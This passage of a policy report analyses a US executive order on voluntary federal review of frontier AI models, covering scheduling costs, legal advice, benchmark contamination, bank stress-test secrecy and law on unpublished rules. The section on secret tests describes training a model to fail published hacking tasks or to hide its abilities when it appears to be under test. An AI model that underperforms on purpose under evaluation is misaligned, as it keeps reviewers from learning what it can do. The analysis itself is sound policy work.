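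The buffer depends on the worst likely case, so even rare extensions lengthen every schedule. If one covered model in five needed 45 days, that would be only 8 percent of all models, but a developer without an early answer would have to add 45 days for each model. The order has no rule for extensions, so a careful planner can't treat 30 days as the limit.

*New AI Executive Order*, a June memo from the law firm Jenner & Block (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, 2026), notes that an earlier draft of the order set a 90-day review period. Under the same assumptions, the average would have been 36 days per model with a known threshold and 90 with an unknown one. Cutting the period to 30 days reduced the waste from 54 days per model to 18. It also lowered the average under an unknown threshold to 30 days, so it helped scheduling more than publishing the threshold for a 90-day review would have.

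The example exaggerates the loss in one respect, because a developer that learns late that its model isn't covered can sometimes launch early, and would often want to if a rival is close behind. It still loses what it spent arranging the later date, and customers who planned around that date may benefit little from the earlier launch.

### What lawyers advised developers

The memos from Skadden, Ropes & Gray and Jenner & Block all date from before the August framework, so their advice is about preparing for a review that did not yet exist. Levi and colleagues tell developers to consider allowing up to 30 days for government access in their release plans. They also recommend starting internal tests of each model's cyber capabilities and deciding which staff will handle a classified evaluation. These staff may need security clearances, which take too long to arrange in the week before a launch.

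Cooper and colleagues likewise tell companies to assess now whether their models are likely to be covered and how taking part would affect their timelines. Without knowing the threshold, a company can only roughly estimate the chance of coverage, but a rough estimate can be enough. In the scheduling example, a developer that is confident the chance is under 5 percent can do without a buffer.

All three firms are concerned about what happens to the model while the government has it. Cooper and colleagues want developers to insist on legal and technical protection against espionage and public requests for disclosure before they hand over any information. Ropes & Gray advise scrutinizing the intellectual property terms, which were still open to negotiation when they wrote. They add that a foreign developer might face problems in its home country if it submits a model to an American intelligence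 agency. Addressing these concerns makes taking part more expensive. Publishing the criteria would not remove them, because they have little to do with the threshold.

The firms agree that the order is voluntary but doubt that this settles whether a developer should take part. Ropes & Gray think that voluntary frameworks with wide participation tend to become standards of care, the level of caution that people expect of a responsible company. Cooper and colleagues predict criticism of any developer that declines the review and later releases a model that harms national security. Both views imply that D in the earlier formula is higher than the text of the order suggests, but neither source gives the figure for D that a company needs to set its safeguards budget.

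### Businesses that depend on a model

When the government delays a new model, a developer's customers keep using the old one and miss an improvement, but when a model is withdrawn, they lose something that their staff and software may already rely on. OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 was a delay for most customers, while Anthropic's June suspension was a withdrawal.

Most of the published advice is about delay. Levi and colleagues advise customers waiting for new frontier models to prepare for later release dates. TechTarget's *What Trump's AI executive order means for CIOs* recommends that businesses check their contracts to see which suppliers are likely to have covered models. It also recommends that new contracts specify who bears the cost when a review delays a product, since neither side controls the timing once a model is under review, and that businesses treat the word "voluntary"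 as provisional.

A contract clause can decide who pays for a delay, but a business needs a substitute it has already tested to keep operating when a model is withdrawn. For example, a company that loses $200,000 a day without its main model would lose $3.6 million in an 18-day suspension, the length of the one in June. If keeping a second model ready costs $300,000 a year and avoids 80 percent of that loss, it pays for itself when the chance of such a suspension is above about 10 percent a year. The company can estimate every figure except that chance, which depends on a standard the government has not published.

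Switching suppliers has become easier because cloud platforms, such as Amazon's Bedrock (Fortune, 2026), sell competing models side by side. But a rival frontier model may be a poor backup. The restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI overlapped in late June, so most businesses could not have switched from Fable 5 to GPT-5.6. An older model is a safer substitute. So is an open-weight model that a business runs on its own computers, because nobody outside the business can switch it off. Both will probably be less capable.

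A suspension creates the most awkward problem for security teams, who lose a defensive tool while attackers keep whatever other tools they have. Fortune points out that companies used the same models the government considered dangerous to find flaws in their own code. A weaker substitute may write acceptable emails but still miss an important flaw. The developer does not count the security teams' loss in its own calculation unless customers later demand compensation or go elsewhere.

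TechTarget also expects reviews to affect trust between suppliers and customers. Some customers may be reassured that the government has tested a model, while others may dislike the oversight. Customers currently have little basis for either reaction, since they may not know that a review took place.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's S-1, the registration document for its first sale of shares to the public, is the best public evidence of how a developer views the risk of government action. The company filed it on October 26, 2026. Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*, based on a copy seen by Reuters, reports that Anthropic told investors about the June suspension and warned that similar actions could occur and could seriously harm its reputation with customers, partners, employees and investors, whatever the outcome.

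The filing also helps explain how losing the government's favor could hurt Anthropic. Government contracts bring in less than 1 percent of the company's annual revenue, so losing all of them would have little direct effect. But Anthropic warns that the government's opinion of it might spread to commercial customers and partners. It also cites earlier conflicts, including the president's February order that federal agencies stop using its models and the Defense Department's decision to designate it a supply-chain risk. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, names the Pentagon in her headline alongside the dangers of the technology itself.

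The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* quotes Anthropic as saying that abilities that emerge only after release could also force it to "withdraw, retrain, or modify deployed models at significant expense". A government reviewer who found such an ability before release might spare the company some of that expense. A developer should subtract any such saving from the cost of taking part in early testing.

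Mint notes that companies routinely warn investors about changes in government policy, and that SpaceX did so in a filing that called strong relationships with US agencies critical to its business. Lawyers write these warnings partly to protect a company from later lawsuits, so they tend to include anything that could go wrong. The warnings Mint describes concern export controls and Anthropic's standing with the government, and include no estimate of the probability of another suspension. Anthropic may be unable to estimate it, because the Commerce Department has not specified which change of circumstances would lead it to reimpose the controls.

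## Secret tests, gaming and the evidence from bank stress tests

Secrecy makes a review harder to prepare for, but a government may accept that if publication would ruin the test. The strongest arguments for secrecy concern the test questions, which a government can hide while publishing its threshold and deadlines. Bank regulators have argued over a similar problem for years, and in 2026 the US Federal Reserve decided to be more open.

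### Questions that end up in training data

Language models learn from text, much of it copied from the public internet. If a benchmark's questions and answers are online, a developer may train on them without intending to, and its model will score higher than its abilities warrant. Researchers call this contamination. A developer can also deliberately train on published questions or close imitations of them.

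A model trained on the test questions looks more capable than it is, so a test for dangerous abilities would overstate the danger. A developer that wants to avoid coverage would instead try to lower its model's score. If the government published 100 hacking tasks, the developer could train the model to fail or refuse those tasks and leave its hacking ability otherwise intact. In a test of safeguards, the developer could block only the published attacks.

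SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems that OpenAI released in August 2024, is a well-documented case of contamination. Developers soon used it to advertise new models. Each problem comes from a bug report in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model has to write a fix without seeing the tests that check it, but the original programmers' fixes are on the internet.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each problem, over 15 turns, to find out what they had memorized. GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem, for some problems. In one case, Gemini reproduced the fix, down to the line numbers, from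 the problem's identification number alone. OpenAI doesn't give the share of the 500 problems that each model had seen.

The company also audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers examined each one. They found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4 percent), which means at least 16 percent of the benchmark's 500 problems are faulty. In 49 problems, the tests were too narrow and rejected correct solutions. For example, one test requires a function called get_annotation, a name the problem description never mentions. In another 26, the tests checked for things the description had not asked for.

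These faults make contamination a bigger advantage, because a model that has memorized the original fix can pass a test that a good programmer would fail. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the task description did not clearly specify, and the model's written reasoning shows that it had memorized the parameter from a later version of the software. On a benchmark of 500 tasks, 31 tasks account for 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the best score had risen in the previous six months (from 74.9 to 80.9 percent). OpenAI shows memorization in only one of the 31, so contamination may not explain them all.

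OpenAI's remedy is to have tests written privately, as in its GDPval benchmark, where professionals write the tasks and trained reviewers grade the answers. This takes a lot of work. For coding, the company recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which draws on both public and private software projects. OpenAI found fewer and milder signs of contamination in that benchmark, and no model reproduced a complete fix word for word. In a later post, OpenAI reports that frontier models' scores on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months, and that it has since audited this benchmark too.

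A rise like that could come from skill, contamination or both, and a private set helps to tell them apart. If a model solves 80 percent of the 731 public tasks but only 65 percent of 100 private tasks of the same difficulty, it has probably seen some of the public tasks, because chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about 10 points with sets of this size. The private set is useful only while it stays private, and if reviewers send the questions to a model on the developer's own servers, the developer may be able to read them.

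This is a strong case for hiding the questions, which also makes it safer to publish the threshold. Suppose a developer knows that a model becomes covered once it solves 40 of 100 hacking tasks, but has never seen the tasks. The obvious way to score 39 is to make the model worse at hacking, which is what the reviewers would want. The developer could also train the model to hide its ability whenever it seems to be under test, but it could try that without knowing the threshold.

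Hidden questions are harder for outsiders to check for faults, however. The engineers found 82 faulty problems because they could read them, and other people could check the benchmark too. Epoch AI, a research organization that runs the benchmark itself, also labels it "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. Nobody outside the government can check a classified cyber benchmark in this way unless officials give them access. A test that rejects correct solutions makes a model look less capable, so this kind of fault in a cyber benchmark could let a dangerous model stay below the threshold.

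### What a cyber benchmark reveals

Publishing hacking tasks could also help attackers. Hickok grants that adversaries could learn which exploits the government can detect, and this is a serious concern. Some tasks may use flaws that nobody has repaired yet, and publishing those would give attackers tools. Gaps in a benchmark could be useful to them too. If it had fifty tasks on office software and none on the systems that run water pumps, a foreign intelligence service might guess where American testers were weakest.

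This argument applies to the tasks and any detailed results, but it applies to the threshold only if the threshold describes a particular attack. An attacker would learn almost nothing from "40 of 100 tasks", but might learn a good deal from "can take over this model of industrial controller". An attacker would also gain nothing from knowing when the thirty-day period starts or who hears an appeal.

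Like Semafor's columnist, Hickok contrasts the review with drug approval and vehicle safety. Test material in those fields can seldom be used as a weapon, so the contrast is more convincing for the review's threshold and procedure than for its test tasks.

### Criteria that are not ready

Another argument is that the science is too young for public standards. The Semafor column that defends the White House's secrecy compares today's models with the airplanes of the 1920s, which took decades of regulation and engineering to make safe, and says safety evaluations depend on what people have learned from past mistakes. A standard published now would be partly a guess, but developers would build to it, customers might treat passing as proof of safety, and officials would find it awkward to admit an error.

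SWE-bench Verified supports this worry. OpenAI created it to fix an earlier benchmark, and had experts review 1,699 problems to choose the 500 it contains. OpenAI then used it to track coding progress under its framework for dangerous capabilities, but stopped using it after 18 months. If a legislature had written a score on SWE-bench Verified into law in 2024, the legal test would now partly measure whether models had memorized the problems.

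Keeping an immature criterion secret does not improve it, because reviewers would still apply their guess and fewer people could correct it. Officials who are unsure of a criterion can publish it with an expiry date. If they have not yet written an outcome standard, they can say so. Developers would then stop trying to work out a hidden rule that doesn't exist, and attackers would learn nothing.

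A better reason to hesitate is that a government cannot make a criterion secret again once it has published it, whereas it can still publish a secret one later. *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (Barr, 2025) raises this objection to publishing the models behind bank stress tests. Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, allows one exception, for models that later change materially. AI tests soon stop being useful and reviewers have to replace them anyway, so premature disclosure probably does less lasting harm there than in banking.

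### Lazear's speeding drivers

Hiding the questions may also make people prepare more broadly, though it can have the opposite effect. In *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, Lazear (2006) explains why, using the example of drivers on a road that the police can only partly patrol. If the police announce where they will be, drivers slow down there and speed everywhere else. If the police keep their positions secret, drivers risk a fine on every mile. They slow down everywhere if the chance of a fine, multiplied by its size, exceeds what speeding is worth to them. Otherwise they speed everywhere, including past the police.

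The same reasoning applies to a model review. Suppose reviewers care about ten kinds of misuse but have time to test only three. A developer loses $100 million for each tested kind that its safeguards fail to stop. If the reviewers announce the three, the developer protects against those if protection costs less than $100 million each. If they choose three at random and keep the choice secret, each kind has a 30 percent chance of being tested, so the expected loss from leaving it unprotected is $30 million. The developer then protects against all ten if protection costs less than $30 million each, and against none if it costs more.

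| Cost of protecting against one kind of misuse | Kinds protected if the three are announced | Kinds protected if the three are secret |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 3 | 10 |
| $50 million | 3 | 0 |
| $120 million | 0 | 0 |

Secrecy therefore works better when preparation is cheap. Lazear advises schools to announce the exact requirements to students who find learning difficult, since they might otherwise give up. A large laboratory that already has a safety team may resemble the developer in the first row of the table, and a firm of sixty people the developer in the second. More testing also makes secrecy more effective. If the reviewers could test six kinds instead of three, the expected loss would rise to $60 million and the developer in the second row would protect against all ten.

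The example assumes that every kind of misuse takes the same effort to prevent and needs its own protection. In practice, one good filter may stop several kinds, so announcing three topics might improve protection on more than three.

In Lazear's model, drivers don't know where the police are, but they know the speed limit and the fine. In the federal AI review, developers also don't know how much reviewers test or what happens after a bad result. If the developer in the first row guesses that each kind has only a 10 percent chance of being on the test, its expected loss is $10 million and it protects against nothing. Officials who want hidden questions to encourage broad preparation should therefore publish the number of tests and the consequences of failing them. Uncertainty about testing and consequences is different from an uncertain standard, where a developer doesn't know how much protection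 is enough.

### How secret models set bank capital

Bank stress tests are the closest long-running example of a partly secret review. US officials first used them in 2009, during the financial crisis. Barr (2025), in *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing*, recalls that they were an emergency measure to restore confidence in the banks. The Federal Reserve, or Fed, now tests the largest banks regularly to see whether they could keep lending through a severe recession.

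The test measures a bank's capital, the money from shareholders and past profits that absorbs losses before depositors and lenders are hurt. Regulators express it as a percentage of the bank's assets, weighted by risk. The Fed invents a recession and uses its own models to project the bank's losses and income over nine quarters. The lowest capital ratio in the projection determines an extra requirement called the stress capital buffer:

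Buffer = (starting ratio − lowest projected ratio) + one year of planned dividends

The buffer is at least 2.5 percent, and the bank must hold it on top of a 4.5 percent minimum. The largest banks also have a surcharge. A bank that uses part of its buffer faces limits on dividends and bonuses.

Suppose a bank has $500 billion of risk-weighted assets and a starting ratio of 12 percent. The Fed projects a low of 9 percent, and planned dividends come to 0.5 percent. The buffer is 3.5 percent, so the bank must hold 8 percent in all, or $40 billion. If the Fed's loss model were slightly harsher and projected a low of 8 percent, the bank would need another $5 billion. Because it could not run the model, the bank could not tell whether its credit card or office loans were riskier than it had thought or the model was wrong.

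Until 2018 the Fed gave only a broad description of its models, according to Duke University's *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2020). From 2019 it provided more information on certain equations and key variables, and showed how the models treated hypothetical loan portfolios, but it still did not fully disclose the models. Banks knew the 4.5 percent minimum, the formula for the buffer and the consequences of falling short, but not the full method the Fed used to estimate losses.

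In *A regulatory stress test to-do list*, Kupiec objects that outsiders cannot check the accuracy of confidential models. Using data from the 2008 crisis, he argues that secrecy and inaccurate models could lead to costly misuse of banks' resources. For instance, if the Fed overestimated losses on small-business loans, banks would make fewer of these loans, and nobody outside the Fed could show that the model was wrong.

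### Gaming and excess caution

The usual defense of secret stress-test models is that banks would exploit the errors in published ones. In *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, Leitner and Williams (2023) agree that disclosure leads to gaming, but they show that under secrecy, banks may avoid investments that would be good for society because they fear failing the test.

A simplified example shows how both can happen. A bank is considering a sound type of loan that would lose 8 percent in a recession. The Fed's model projects a loss of either 6 or 12 percent, with equal probability, and the bank fails the stress test if the projected loss is above 9 percent. The bank earns 3 if it makes the loans and loses 10 if it fails the test. If the model is secret, the bank has an even chance of failing, so it expects to earn 3 and lose 5, and it turns the borrowers away even though the loans are sound.

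The bank could also make a bad type of loan, which would lose 15 percent, although the model projects a loss of either 8 or 16 percent. Secrecy deters these loans too, for the same reason. If the Fed publishes the model, the bank can look up each projection before it lends. It will then make the sound loans when the model projects 6 percent, but also the bad ones when the model wrongly projects 8 percent.

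Leitner and Williams point out that the regulator can prevent excess caution by making the test easier. If the Fed in the example raises the limit from 9 to 13 percent and keeps the model secret, the sound loans always pass, so the bank makes them. The bad loans still have an even chance of failing, so the bank still avoids them.

| Arrangement | Sound loans | Bad loans |
|---|---|---|
| Secret model, limit of 9 percent | Never made | Never made |
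| Published model, limit of 9 percent | Made if the model projects 6 percent | Made if the model projects 8 percent |
| Secret model, limit of 13 percent | Always made | Never made |

Leitner and Williams find that some disclosure may still be best, for example if banks have a strong appetite for risk, even though the last row appears to favor secrecy. Suppose the bad loans earn the bank 6 instead of 3. Under the secret model with the easier limit, the bank expects to gain 6 and lose 5, so it always makes these loans. If the Fed published the model, the bank would make them only when it knew they would pass, which is half the time.

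In a 2017 version of the paper issued by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, Leitner and Williams find that secrecy is not the best policy if the regulator can choose the passing standard but is uncertain enough about the banks. This may matter for AI, since officials reviewing a new model know less about it than its developer does. All of these results are theoretical and do not measure how much banks would game a published stress-test model or how many good loans secrecy prevents.

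In the example, the limit is public and only the stress-test model is secret, so the bank knows when the test becomes easier. An AI developer might leave out a useful feature, such as finding flaws in a customer's own code, for fear that reviewers would count it as a dangerous ability. Relaxing a classified threshold would not change that decision, or the developer's spending on safeguards, because the developer would not know the threshold had changed.

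### The lawsuit and the decision to publish

Banks had long complained about the models. On December 24, 2024, the Bank Policy Institute, a trade group, announced that banks and business groups were suing the Fed over the tests, according to a Senate Banking Committee document. Hintze (2026), writing for a risk managers' association, says they argued that opaque models produced volatile and sometimes unjust results. The Fed had said that same month that it would revise the tests. PwC's *Our Take* (2025) explains that the parties later asked the court to pause the case, and that the Fed said it intended to disclose its models and take public comments on major changes.

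On October 24, 2025, the Federal Reserve (2025) released details of its stress test models and asked for comments on them, on its framework for designing hypothetical recessions, and on the recession it planned to use in 2026. Stephen Miran, a governor who supported the proposal, wrote that the test had been "obscure since inception" and had not yet faced the scrutiny that disclosure would bring, according to American Banker.

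Barr opposed publishing the stress test models. He expects banks to move into assets whose risks the models underestimate, and to arrange temporary hedges that improve their test results but would be hard to maintain in a real crisis. If many banks bought the same assets, the system would become more fragile. He also predicts that banks will object to the parts of a model that raise their requirements but not to those that are too lenient, so public comments will gradually weaken the test. Banks might also neglect their own risk models, producing what he calls a "model monoculture".

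In a speech a month earlier, Barr had compared full transparency to handing out the test in advance, according to FindKnowDo's *Fed Governor Recommends Alternative to Proposed Stress Test Changes*. Publishing a loss model goes further in one respect, because a bank can run different portfolios through it until one passes. Developers could not do the same with a published threshold for AI models unless they also had the test tasks.

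In his statement, Barr calculates that the Fed's new models for credit, market and operational risk would have raised projected capital ratios by about one percentage point in the 2024 or 2025 tests, or about $115 billion. This increase would come from changing the models, not from publishing them. The Fed says changes to its income model would largely offset the increase, but Barr doubts the offset will last. He also complains that the Fed admits in its proposal that gaming will increase but does not try to estimate by how much.

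In February 2026, the Federal Reserve voted to leave banks' capital buffers unchanged until 2027, when it could calculate new ones with models that took public comments into account (Federal Reserve, 2026). Barr had warned that public comment would make the tests stagnate. In *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, Barr (2026) argues that the freeze proved him right because it kept the buffers at outdated levels. The freeze is some evidence for his view, but a one-year pause to introduce a new system is weaker evidence than a delay that recurred every year would be.

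In the June test, which mostly used the 2025 models, the Federal Reserve projected loan losses of more than $708 billion at 32 banks, but their combined capital ratio fell by only 1.6 percentage points and all stayed above the minimum. This was the smallest decline since the Fed reformed the tests in 2020, according to *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* (Campbell, 2026). The Fed attributes the improvement over 2025 mainly to higher interest income.

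On September 30, 2026, the Fed's board voted 6 to 1 to make the reforms final (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The Fed will ask for comments every year on its scenarios and on major changes to its models, and will average each bank's results over two years. The averaging begins in 2028 (鲍, *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn). Banks with large trading operations will face two hypothetical market shocks each year, and the Fed will count whichever causes the larger loss. That should make gaming harder, since a hedge against one shock may not help with the other.

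The Fed expects the changes to cut yearly swings in capital requirements by about half without materially changing their overall level. Averaging results over two years could achieve much of this by itself. If a bank's result jumps from 3 to 5 percent in one year, the average rises only from 3 to 4. The Fed could therefore have addressed much of the banks' complaint about volatility while keeping its models secret, although averaging would not have shown a bank why its result had jumped.

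As far as the public record shows, nobody has yet measured how publication affects banks' behavior. The 2026 test could not provide a good measurement because its results did not affect capital requirements, so banks had little to gain by gaming it. After the test, banks paid out more to shareholders than in the previous record year, 2019, according to 鲍. This fits Barr's prediction that banks would hold less spare capital under a more predictable test, but strong profits could explain the payouts just as well. The tests from 2027 onward will offer better evidence, especially if researchers can see whether banks move into assets that the published models treat leniently.

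Some critics would rather the Fed stopped using the test to set capital requirements. Christopher Appel, a former Fed official now at the advocacy group Better Markets, wants supervisors to use it as a flexible tool for finding weaknesses and challenging banks' assumptions. Barr has suggested something similar, with standard buffers set by regulation. Banks would have little reason to game a test that did not set their requirements, and less reason to demand to see its models. The federal AI review was supposed to work this way, since it formally has no consequences for a model's release.

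### Where the comparison fails

According to the Federal Reserve's methodology, stress tests are compulsory for American bank holding companies and foreign banks' US holding companies with at least $100 billion in assets. These companies must take the test even if they dislike the Fed's secret models, whereas an AI developer can decline a voluntary review. Secrecy may therefore reduce the number of AI models that officials see at all.

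Banks also take the test on a regular cycle, so they can set aside staff for it and compare this year's result with last year's. A developer might go through the federal review once for each major model, and by the next review the underlying model, and perhaps the benchmark, will have changed.

The Fed publishes the results of its stress tests, so a bank with unusually high projected credit card losses can compare them with its competitors' losses and form some idea of how the secret model works, as can investors and researchers. AI developers cannot learn from one another's results, because the government does not publish the outcomes of its AI reviews and CAISI has stopped most of its public reports. A secret criterion is therefore likely to cause developers more uncertainty than the loss models caused banks.

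Gaming a test probably costs an AI developer less than it costs a bank. To exploit an error in the Fed's model, a bank has to buy different assets or pay for hedges, and it bears any losses on them. A developer that obtained a few hundred test questions could train a nearly finished model on them in an afternoon.

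## Whether a government may apply criteria it does not publish

Secret criteria can make a test harder to game, but a government needs the legal right to act on them. American agencies generally may not enforce an unpublished rule against someone who had no notice of it. This protection is weaker if the rule is classified, if officials write to one company instead of making a general rule, or if taking part is voluntary. Almost every federal action on frontier models in 2026 meets at least one of these conditions. The best-documented court case so far is therefore about whether the public may read the federal framework, not whether the government may use it.

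### The rules against secret law

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) requires agencies to publish some material even when no one requests it. They must publish their general rules and policies in the Federal Register, the government's daily gazette, and post online their other policy statements and any staff instructions that affect the public. An agency that fails to publish a general rule may not use it against a person who lacked "actual and timely notice" of its terms.

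An agency can therefore make up for not publishing a rule by telling the people it affects. If an agency refused to buy a model for failing an unpublished standard, a developer that had read the standard at a White House briefing would have little ground to complain under this provision, but a firm of sixty people that had never seen it would have a better case.

FOIA's exemptions apply to these publication duties as well as to requests for records. An agency doesn't have to publish a properly classified threshold, so the statute offers little help against the most secret part of the federal review.

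The fair-notice principle, which comes from the Constitution's guarantee of due process, bars the government from punishing people under a rule they could not have understood in advance. In *General Electric v. EPA* (1995), the federal appeals court in Washington threw out a $25,000 fine for the way General Electric had handled a contaminated solvent. The court accepted the Environmental Protection Agency's reading of its own published rules, but found that the company could not have known of that reading beforehand. Publishing a rule therefore does not by itself guarantee fair notice. If officials published the reported definition of a covered model and fined a developer under it, the developer could still object that it could not have known from the term "state-of-the-art" where the threshold was.

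The Administrative Procedure Act's notice-and-comment procedure requires an agency to publish a proposal, accept written comments from anyone, and explain its final choice before it adopts a binding rule. Under this procedure, the firms left out of the August briefing would have had the same opportunity as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to criticize the draft framework.

The president is not an agency under that act, so he could sign Executive Order 14409 without taking comments. The agencies that carried it out have other exceptions. One covers military functions, which probably include the National Security Agency's setting of a threshold for cyber capabilities. Another covers general statements of policy, which describe how an agency intends to act without binding anyone. The framework may be such a statement, but FOIA requires agencies to publish general policies even when they need not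 take comments on them. The government would still need a FOIA exemption to keep the framework secret.

### Why a voluntary program may escape them

Under Section 5(c), the White House order creates no enforceable rights, so developers cannot sue over its terms. The section does not remove rights under FOIA, the Administrative Procedure Act or the Constitution, because a president cannot override those by order. Section 5(b) also requires agencies to carry out the order "consistent with applicable law".

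A developer that relied on those other laws would still have trouble showing that the government had made a decision it could challenge. Courts normally review an agency's decision only if it is final and has legal consequences, and a developer is still formally free to release a model that reviewers dislike. The government could also point to section 3(c), which rules out reading the review as a licensing scheme.

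However, a court may treat a program as binding even if the government calls it voluntary. The appeals court in Washington considered a similar program in *Chamber of Commerce v. Department of Labor* (1999). The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) planned to inspect thousands of workplaces with high injury rates. Employers could cut their chance of an inspection by 70 to 90 percent by joining a program with requirements beyond those in the law. They were free to refuse, but the court found that the program was in practice a binding rule and struck it down because OSHA had not taken public comments.

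A frontier developer could make the same argument about export controls instead of inspections. A legal commentary on Mondaq suggests that participation may be "closer to de facto mandatory in practice", given the risk of national security scrutiny. But OSHA had put its terms in writing, whereas the evidence of pressure on AI developers comes mostly from anonymous remarks and a June letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick tied Anthropic's freedom from controls to its future cooperation. That letter concerned a separate legal power and a single company.

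The framework's terms of participation might be the best evidence for or against such a claim, but developers outside the process cannot read them. Developers inside the process have read them, but they have the most to lose by suing the officials who will handle their next model. Protect Democracy argues more broadly in its complaint that courts cannot review government action they cannot identify.

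### The authority for the June directive

The directive that took Anthropic's models offline was compulsory, so the government could not defend it as part of a voluntary program. Protect Democracy alleges that officials relied on an export-control power never before used to control access to an AI model. A new use of a power can be lawful, but there are few precedents for judging this one.

Commerce's published export regulations let officials impose a license requirement on a single company by sending it what exporters call an "is informed" letter. One ground for a letter is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, which closely matches the reason Lutnick reportedly gave Anthropic. The government used the same method in August 2022, when it notified the chipmaker Nvidia that it needed a license to sell its most advanced AI chips to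 China. Commerce published a general rule that October.

If Lutnick used this power, he probably did not need to publish a rule about Fable 5 or Mythos 5 first. The regulation allowing such letters is public, and the letter gave Anthropic notice of the new requirement before any penalty could apply. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 also exempts export controls from notice-and-comment rulemaking and from ordinary judicial review under the Administrative Procedure Act, but not from FOIA.

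Anthropic could still have disputed whether the regulation covered its models. A foreign customer who uses Fable receives answers but not the model itself, so it is debatable whether anything controlled has been exported. A valid procedure for sending letters would not help the government if the law did not cover this kind of access.

Anthropic could also have argued that due process entitled it to more detailed reasons than Lutnick's letter gave. In *Ralls Corp. v. CFIUS* (2014), the president had ordered Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, to sell its wind farm projects near a naval site in Oregon. The federal appeals court in Washington ruled that due process entitled Ralls to see the unclassified evidence against it and to respond. Anthropic's position was weaker in one respect, because Ralls was losing property it already owned, while Anthropic faced a licensing requirement that officials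 lifted in 18 days. Anthropic negotiated instead of going to court.

Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) bases part of its account of the directive on a complaint that a company called Legion LegalTech filed against the United States on June 23.

The government's position would be weaker if officials were applying an unwritten general policy. An administration official told Axios in June that any model at or above the bar set by Mythos would have to go through the administration. If Commerce has adopted that bar as a policy for every developer, the individual-letter exception no longer covers what it is doing, and FOIA's publication duties apply. However, a single remark by an unnamed official is weak evidence of such a policy.

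### Two passengers and two unpublished rules

Courts in Europe and the United States have each ruled on a case about an airline passenger held to security rules that the passenger could not read. The passenger won in Europe and lost in the United States.

In September 2005, Gottfried Heinrich tried to take tennis rackets onto a plane in Vienna as hand luggage. Security staff told him rackets were prohibited. He boarded with them anyway, and staff made him leave the aircraft. The European rules on aviation security were public, but the European Commission had put the detailed list of prohibited articles in an annex that it did not publish. Heinrich sued in Austria, and the Austrian court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether an unpublished annex could bind him.

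The Court of Justice ruled in March 2009 that the unpublished annex could not impose obligations on individuals. The treaty required regulations to be published in the EU's Official Journal, and people must be able to find out exactly what their legal obligations are. Security staff had told Heinrich about the ban at the airport, but that did not make up for the missing publication. The court left the Commission free to keep other security measures secret, such as instructions to airport staff, as long as they imposed no duties on the public.

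John Gilmore's case began on July 4, 2002, when he tried to fly to Washington from two airports in the San Francisco Bay Area without showing identification. Airline staff said the government required identification, but nobody would show him the rule. At San Francisco, they offered him a more thorough search instead, but he refused that too. The policy was in a security directive that the government withheld as "sensitive security information", a category of protected but unclassified information.

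In *Gilmore v. Gonzales* (2006), the federal appeals court for the western states read the directive in private and rejected Gilmore's challenge. It held that he had enough notice because airline staff had told him what he had to do, and that the ban on vague penal rules did not apply because he faced no punishment beyond missing his flight. The court also found that he had no constitutional right to travel by any particular means of transport, and that the request for identification was not an unlawful search. The Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal.

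| | *Heinrich* | *Gilmore* |
|---|---|---|
| What the government withheld | List of articles prohibited in hand luggage | Directive on passenger identification |
| What staff told the passenger | Rackets are prohibited | Show identification or accept a closer search |
| Effect of telling him | Did not replace publication | Gave him enough notice |
| Result | Annex could not bind individuals | Government could apply the policy |

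Under *Heinrich*, the European Commission could not bind AI developers with an unpublished compute threshold. It can still send a decision to one company without first publishing it as a general rule, because under EU law an individual decision takes effect once its addressee is notified. Designating a model below the threshold works in roughly this way.

*Gilmore* is more useful to the US government, and it binds federal trial courts in California, where Anthropic and OpenAI have their headquarters. A company that has read the framework at a briefing has had at least as much notice as Gilmore got from an airline clerk. A company outside the process has had none, but its only complaint would be that it wasn't told about a voluntary program. The comparison fails if officials go beyond the framework and impose penalties, because the court stressed that Gilmore had not faced any. It also requires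 that the company know what would satisfy the authorities. Gilmore could have boarded after a search, but a developer may not know which safeguards would be enough.

### The Protect Democracy lawsuit

On August 7, 2026, four days after a White House official confirmed that the framework was complete, Protect Democracy requested records from the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House's science office, the Treasury, and Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security. The group's *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) covers the framework's full text and legal authority, and the companies that had joined or might join.

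Protect Democracy asked for similar records about GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse that the order created to coordinate the discovery and repair of software flaws. It also asked for faster processing, which FOIA allows when a requester's main activity is informing the public and the public urgently needs to know about something the government is doing. Among its reasons, the group cited reporting on companies' donations to President Trump's political interests. It worried that such relationships could affect which AI companies got favorable treatment, but offered no evidence that they had.

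The National Cyber Director's office replied on August 17 that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. The science office asked Protect Democracy to send the request another way, and Protect Democracy resent it on August 25. According to the complaint, the Treasury and the Commerce bureau did not answer the request for expedited processing within the ten days the law allows.

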